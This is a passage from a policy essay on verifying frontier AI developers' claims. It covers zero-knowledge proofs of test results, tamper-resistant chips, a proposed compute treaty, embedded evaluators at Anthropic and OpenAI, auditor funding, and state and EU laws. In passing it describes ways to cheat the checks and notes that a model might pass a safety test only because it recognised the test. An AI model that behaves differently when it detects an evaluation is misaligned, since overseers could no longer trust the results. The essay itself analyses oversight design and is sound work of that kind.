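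An attestation also requires trust in the chip maker, because the scheme relies on the maker's keys and firmware. That may be acceptable to a customer who mainly distrusts the AI developer. It would be much less acceptable to China if an American company made the chips, or to the United States if a Chinese company did.

### Proving a test result on hidden weights

*Zero-knowledge proofs* avoid the need to trust the chip. They let a developer convince others that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tests of language models. The auditor chooses what to measure, and the developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor reveals the test questions. Otherwise, the developer could train a special version to do well on those questions. The developer then runs the test and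 produces a proof that the committed weights got the stated score.

For an input of 512 tokens (words or word fragments), producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the main operations in the model, so a complete proof would take longer. Supporting a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean runs. Proving them all at 131 seconds each would take about 45 days on the same equipment. More machines would shorten this, but frontier models are far larger.

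*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its own method is thousands of times faster, but the proofs include some of the model's weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its method supports a model with 671 billion parameters and that checking time doesn't grow with model size. That helps whoever checks the proof, but the developer still has to produce it.

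Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

A proof about a test also doesn't show which model customers get. To show that, the developer would have to prove that its answers to customers came from the same committed weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that the most efficient earlier system took roughly 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process a prompt. *NanoZK* (2026) is therefore meant for audits and random samples rather than live conversation. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The sample would have to be chosen after the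 developer had committed to its answers, because otherwise the developer could use the right model only for the sampled ones.

Most of these systems prove results for a simplified copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, so its answers can differ slightly from those of the model in use. Song's method works with the model's actual arithmetic, but it took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. It also checks only random parts of the calculation, so at its default setting a developer could replace just under half of the words in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

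### Chips that enforce a limit

The methods described so far report what a developer has done. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, could also stop the developer from breaking a rule. *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This "guarantee processor" would check the chip's work against agreed rules, then report the result or block the work. If someone tried to open the case, the device would disable itself.

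Rival countries would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the countries design it together, or that each side supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking whenever the two processors give different results. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in 1,000 and a cheater had slipped in 1,000 faulty ones, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one faulty device. With 3,000 faulty devices, the chance would be 95%.

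Sampling works here because a cheater needs many faulty devices to secretly train a large model. Stealing a model from the system might take only one faulty device, which this sample would almost certainly miss.

FlexHEGs are still a proposal, although some components exist, including the formally verified operating-system kernel seL4. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread relatively quickly once countries agreed on it, but that very high assurance would take longer. Baker and colleagues counted only $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024.

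### Combining the checks

No single check covers every way to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the declared work took place, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheater will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of three kinds but only 30% of the fourth, a cheater would be caught only about 30% of the time.

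They propose six layers of checks, each of which would address all four questions:

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Versions exist, but they need much stronger security and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware, and how to match the data to the declared work is unsolved |
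| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with training they have partly repeated | Needs sensors, secure computers and better tests for false records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to use, but with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and familiar, but depends on how well people lie |
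| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Already familiar, and possible without the other side's help |

They expect that people will be able to get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could start sooner and would make the technical layers harder to defeat, because tampering with thousands of chips takes many people.

How much protection this gives depends on how many people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. AI systems that do more of the research could make such small teams possible. Loyalty and fear can keep even large groups silent, as they did for years at Biopreparat.

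### A proposed treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), gives an example of the rules these checks might support. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades.

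The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 basic arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

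If each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. One hidden group of 16 therefore poses little threat to the ban on large runs. But a hundred such groups could reach the upper limit in two weeks if they could train one model together without losing speed. This is why the proposal would also restrict research that might undermine monitoring.

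Governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections, then track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, because the technology for checking them remotely isn't ready. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

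### Research that needs few chips

A limit on large training runs doesn't stop people from finding better training methods, which let them build a more capable model with the same computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper calls computing on this scale "effectively undetectable".

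Restrictions on research can still be useful. Many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher also thinks only tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute meaningfully. He lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, and full-time inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Five of them are not really verification, and some are not ready to use. He informally guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this estimate speculative.

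Better methods would gradually weaken the limits on chips as well. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell by two thirds every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years and 14 after six, which is fewer than the treaty allows anyone to keep unmonitored. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against them. Verification is therefore more useful for a pause of a few years than for a ban lasting decades.

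### Secrets and misuse

Technical checks could ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Inspectors could run their tests on a jointly secured computer that releases only a pass or fail result. They would learn whether a training run stayed within the limit, but not how the developer trained the model. But the equipment has to work as intended, and a flaw in it could expose the world's most valuable models. In the early years of the proposed treaty, when inspectors would need physical access, governments would face much the same tradeoff between transparency and security as in earlier arms agreements.

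If chips stop working without regular permission, whoever grants the permission can enforce a treaty, but can also shut down another country's data centres in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger. Alternatively, inspectors could see every permission without having the power to refuse one, but the controls could then only report violations, not prevent them.

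Scher's list includes measures for watching researchers, such as sting operations, monitoring software on work computers, and research into lie detection. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. This risk is hard to avoid, since research that leaves almost no physical trace can be policed only by watching people.

### Following a rule and being safe

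Even perfect versions of these methods could confirm only that a developer followed a rule. A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP might still be dangerous. Proof that a model scored 99% on a safety test would be weak evidence that the model is safe if it behaved well only because it recognised the test. Baker and colleagues accept that someone has to show separately that the technical rules achieve their purpose.

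Rivals may not need to inspect each other's safety work to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each firm only has to find out soon enough whether the other has sped up. Similarly, the inspectors who counted missiles under the INF Treaty didn't need to agree on how likely a nuclear war was. A limit on training could be too strict or too loose and still assure each side that the other was not pulling ahead.

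Such checks could help with one of Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay, because reliable accounts of competitors' computing power would be part of the evidence that Anthropic is well ahead. They would help very little with the other promise, which depends on how safe the competitors are.

The rule also has to limit whatever gives a developer an advantage. If one country finds a training method ten times as efficient, it can pull far ahead without breaking a limit on computing power, and inspectors would correctly report that it had complied. If the limit is too high, both countries can comply with the agreement and still build a system neither can control. They might even take more risks if they mistook proof of compliance for proof of safety.

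## Outside auditors: access, payment and legal duties

Chip records can show how much computing power a developer used, but not why its managers approved a release or what worried its staff. To find that out, someone has to read internal documents and question people. Brundage and colleagues call this *frontier AI auditing*, which they define as a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards.

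An auditor needs access to evidence not selected by the developer and to the developer's employees, who must be able to answer questions without risking their jobs. The auditor must also be free to publish unwelcome findings and financially able to lose the developer as a client. The developer must face consequences for false claims, or it has little reason to tell the truth.

### How much an auditor sees

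The four assurance levels in the 2026 auditing paper differ mainly in access:

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
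| AAL-3 | Every model in full, the training data, internal messages about safety, and any relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering, the chips themselves, and sites visited at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assume that serious investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

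A frontier developer can easily afford these sums, but qualified people are scarce. METR, probably the best-known evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Developers also leave little time for testing. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

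Even a government body can lack the time or access to check a company's safety claim. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. But the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

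### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

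METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that six people are better than none but can't audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping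 up with its internal documents.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four outside organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

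OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

The lack of access to internal messages matters because staff don't write them for an auditor. An assessor who could read the messages OpenAI's staff sent each other after the 27 June security alert might be able to confirm why they kept the tests running, but one who sees only documents that OpenAI supplies for an agreed task probably could not.

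### What evaluators may publish

Access doesn't help the public much if the evaluator can't report what it found. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later agreed that it could not veto the embedded METR team's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

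An earlier project shows how much redaction can remove. From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. For all developers' models combined, the figure is 1.4.

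Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses in the report that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant.

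Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between transparency and security in arms control. His reason is serious, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect, and readers can't tell how much of the redacted text would have helped a rival.

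Even so, METR contradicted Anthropic on whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, outsiders rarely had the evidence to dispute such a judgement. Now the public can compare METR's judgement with Anthropic's, although it still can't see most of the evidence.

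### Staff who talk to evaluators

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the company's inquiry.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been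 unable to get it removed.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers.

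That belief isn't evidence, and both accounts could be partly true. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and Korbak and Balesni may not know all of OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them. But OpenAI published no details that would let anyone check its explanation. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even justified dismissals could have this effect, because remaining employees can't tell which conversations are safe.

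A written list of approved contacts, like the one in Apollo's agreement, partly solves this problem. Employees on the list know that they are allowed to talk, but the rest know that the assessors will have to involve OpenAI, which gives anyone among them with an embarrassing story a strong reason to keep quiet. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help most with information that a manager would rather keep from an auditor.

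### Who pays

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which two METR employees and a contractor carried out. It wasn't paid for the Anthropic study either, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR can afford to do this work unpaid because it receives donations. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

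Working without a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR has disclosed that free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A developer that dislikes a report could choose not to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator whose donors fear AI could also be under some pressure to find danger.

Other evaluators do take money from developers. Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and pays Faculty directly for its work. Another part of Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. An unfavourable report from Faculty could therefore put that partnership at risk as well as the evaluation fee. Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources.

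In financial auditing, an accounting firm may have to take precautions if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI evaluators could stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. At AAL-3, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

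Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million based on 2025 figures. A similar system made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

Who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If a developer can try five auditors and publish only the result it likes, the chance that at least one misses the fault is about 67%, even if all five are honest and work independently. A fund that assigned one auditor would keep the chance at 20%. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin would also help.

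### What the law requires

Experts have supported outside audits since before most of these disputes. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that developers of very advanced AI should have third parties audit their models. A 2024 survey of 76 experts by Risto Uuk and colleagues compared 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI, and third-party audits before release were among the three that stood out. These surveys are good evidence that experts agree in principle, but the respondents had little experience of such audits, and people can favour audits without agreeing on who should pay for them.

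No American law now in force requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to do so. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it applies from January 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Each developer must commission an independent audit of its compliance and publish a summary, so it chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

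California passed two laws in September to prepare for AI audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Customers can use a registry to check whether an auditor is recognised, but a registry alone doesn't require any developer to hire one.

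New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It relies on the developers' own accounts and doesn't require an outside audit.

The European Union's AI Act encourages outside evaluation without requiring it of every developer. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice agree to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models in most cases, and to give them adequate access, information and time. They also agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where this would help to assess or reduce the risk. The European Commission can also examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of these arrangements, only this one lets a public authority choose the examiner without the developer's agreement.

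The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July by a Democrat and a Republican and not yet law, would have the federal government license verification organisations. The one-page White House accord of 29 September, signed by executives of six companies, includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The company chooses the auditor, and how to pay auditors and what they should report remain open questions.

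Penalties for false statements vary widely. Breaking the White House accord carries none. Under SB 53, another California law, a developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than a day's sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor announced penalties under the RAISE Act of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, covering both false statements and missing reports. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

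More general laws may matter as much. American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims to customers, and a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors. That liability could soon apply to Anthropic, which is preparing to list on the stock market. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

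Penalties and audits depend on each other, as the Gujarat trial suggested. A large fine doesn't deter false claims that nobody can detect, and an auditor who exposes a false claim achieves little if the developer can ignore the report.

### Licensed private verifiers

The main dispute is about who should check developers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, favours the verification organisations that California and the FRONTIER Act have taken up. Under Fathom's proposal, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers can choose to take part, and those that earn a certificate get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to ensure the outcomes can lose its licence.

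Freedman argues that this separates technical facts from political decisions. He also thinks government oversight is necessary, because verifiers that depend on large AI companies for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similar system in 2023. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail, and that private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve the outcomes governments set.

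Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects competition to have the opposite effect. A developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so verifiers that do the minimum will win its business. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which had government approval too. The penalties for their lenient ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl adds that the accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Governments are also reluctant to put a large accounting firm out of business because there are so few.

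Customers may not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because the building might burn down, but someone who buys an AI service may bear little of the harm from a catastrophe and may prefer a developer that spends its money on useful features. Scholl also points out that under Hadfield and Clark's plan, unlike Fathom's, the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties without cutting off its own income.

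The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent when failures are rare. Suppose a verifier will lose a client worth $1 million a year if it refuses to certify an unsafe model. If a false certificate has a 1% chance of being exposed, refusing makes financial sense only if the licence is worth more than $100 million. If a second team rechecks enough of the work to raise that chance to 20%, the threshold falls to $5 million.

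Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, but objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make them innovate. The Gujarat trial suggests that random assignment need not remove competition, because randomly assigned auditors there could still earn more for accurate readings. AI verifiers could compete in the same way on claims with a checkable answer. Scholl's objection is much stronger for judgements that nobody can check in time to pay a bonus.

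Protection from lawsuits makes the quality of the certificate more important, because a developer with a mistaken certificate would have a weaker safety control than it thinks and would face less liability if that control failed.

Brundage and colleagues also prefer private auditors, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. But they want a public body to set standards, inspect the auditors' work and revoke the accreditation of those who do it badly. Such a body could perform the rechecks in the example above. It would need its own experts, so private auditing reduces the government's need for expertise but doesn't remove it.

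### Whether a trusted audit speeds development

Supporters of auditing say one benefit is faster adoption of AI. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to give customers, investors and insurers the confidence to use and finance AI, especially in high-stakes industries. They cite American aviation, where industry leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought aircraft couldn't reach their commercial potential without such rules. According to Reuters, AI companies similarly present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down.

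An effective audit could lead to more powerful systems sooner. Whether this does more harm than good depends partly on how well the audit separates careful developers from careless ones.

Suppose 100 companies use AI, half from a careful developer and half from a careless one. Each customer of the careful developer adds 1 unit of expected harm and each customer of the careless one adds 10, for a total of 550. If a reliable audit moves every customer to the careful developer and also doubles the number of customers, the total falls to 200. The number of customers would have to grow to more than 5.5 times its original level before the audit increased total harm. If the audit instead passes both developers and doubles the number of customers, the total rises to 1,100.

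This example covers only harm that grows with the number of customers. The risk of a catastrophe may depend more on how capable the most advanced model is, and a favorable audit of today's model helps its developer raise money for a more powerful one that nobody has audited. Investors might reasonably treat a clean report as a sign that the company is careful, but not as evidence that the next model's safeguards will hold.

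Nobody has measured how much audits affect investment in AI, and the industry was already attracting large investments before embedded evaluators existed. Audits may therefore do little to speed up AI development. They could also slow it, since findings such as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold might persuade a regulator to intervene. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate should lapse when the model, its safeguards or its use changes materially. Under that rule, a developer would need a new audit for each more powerful model, and a bad result could stop the release if someone had the authority to enforce it.
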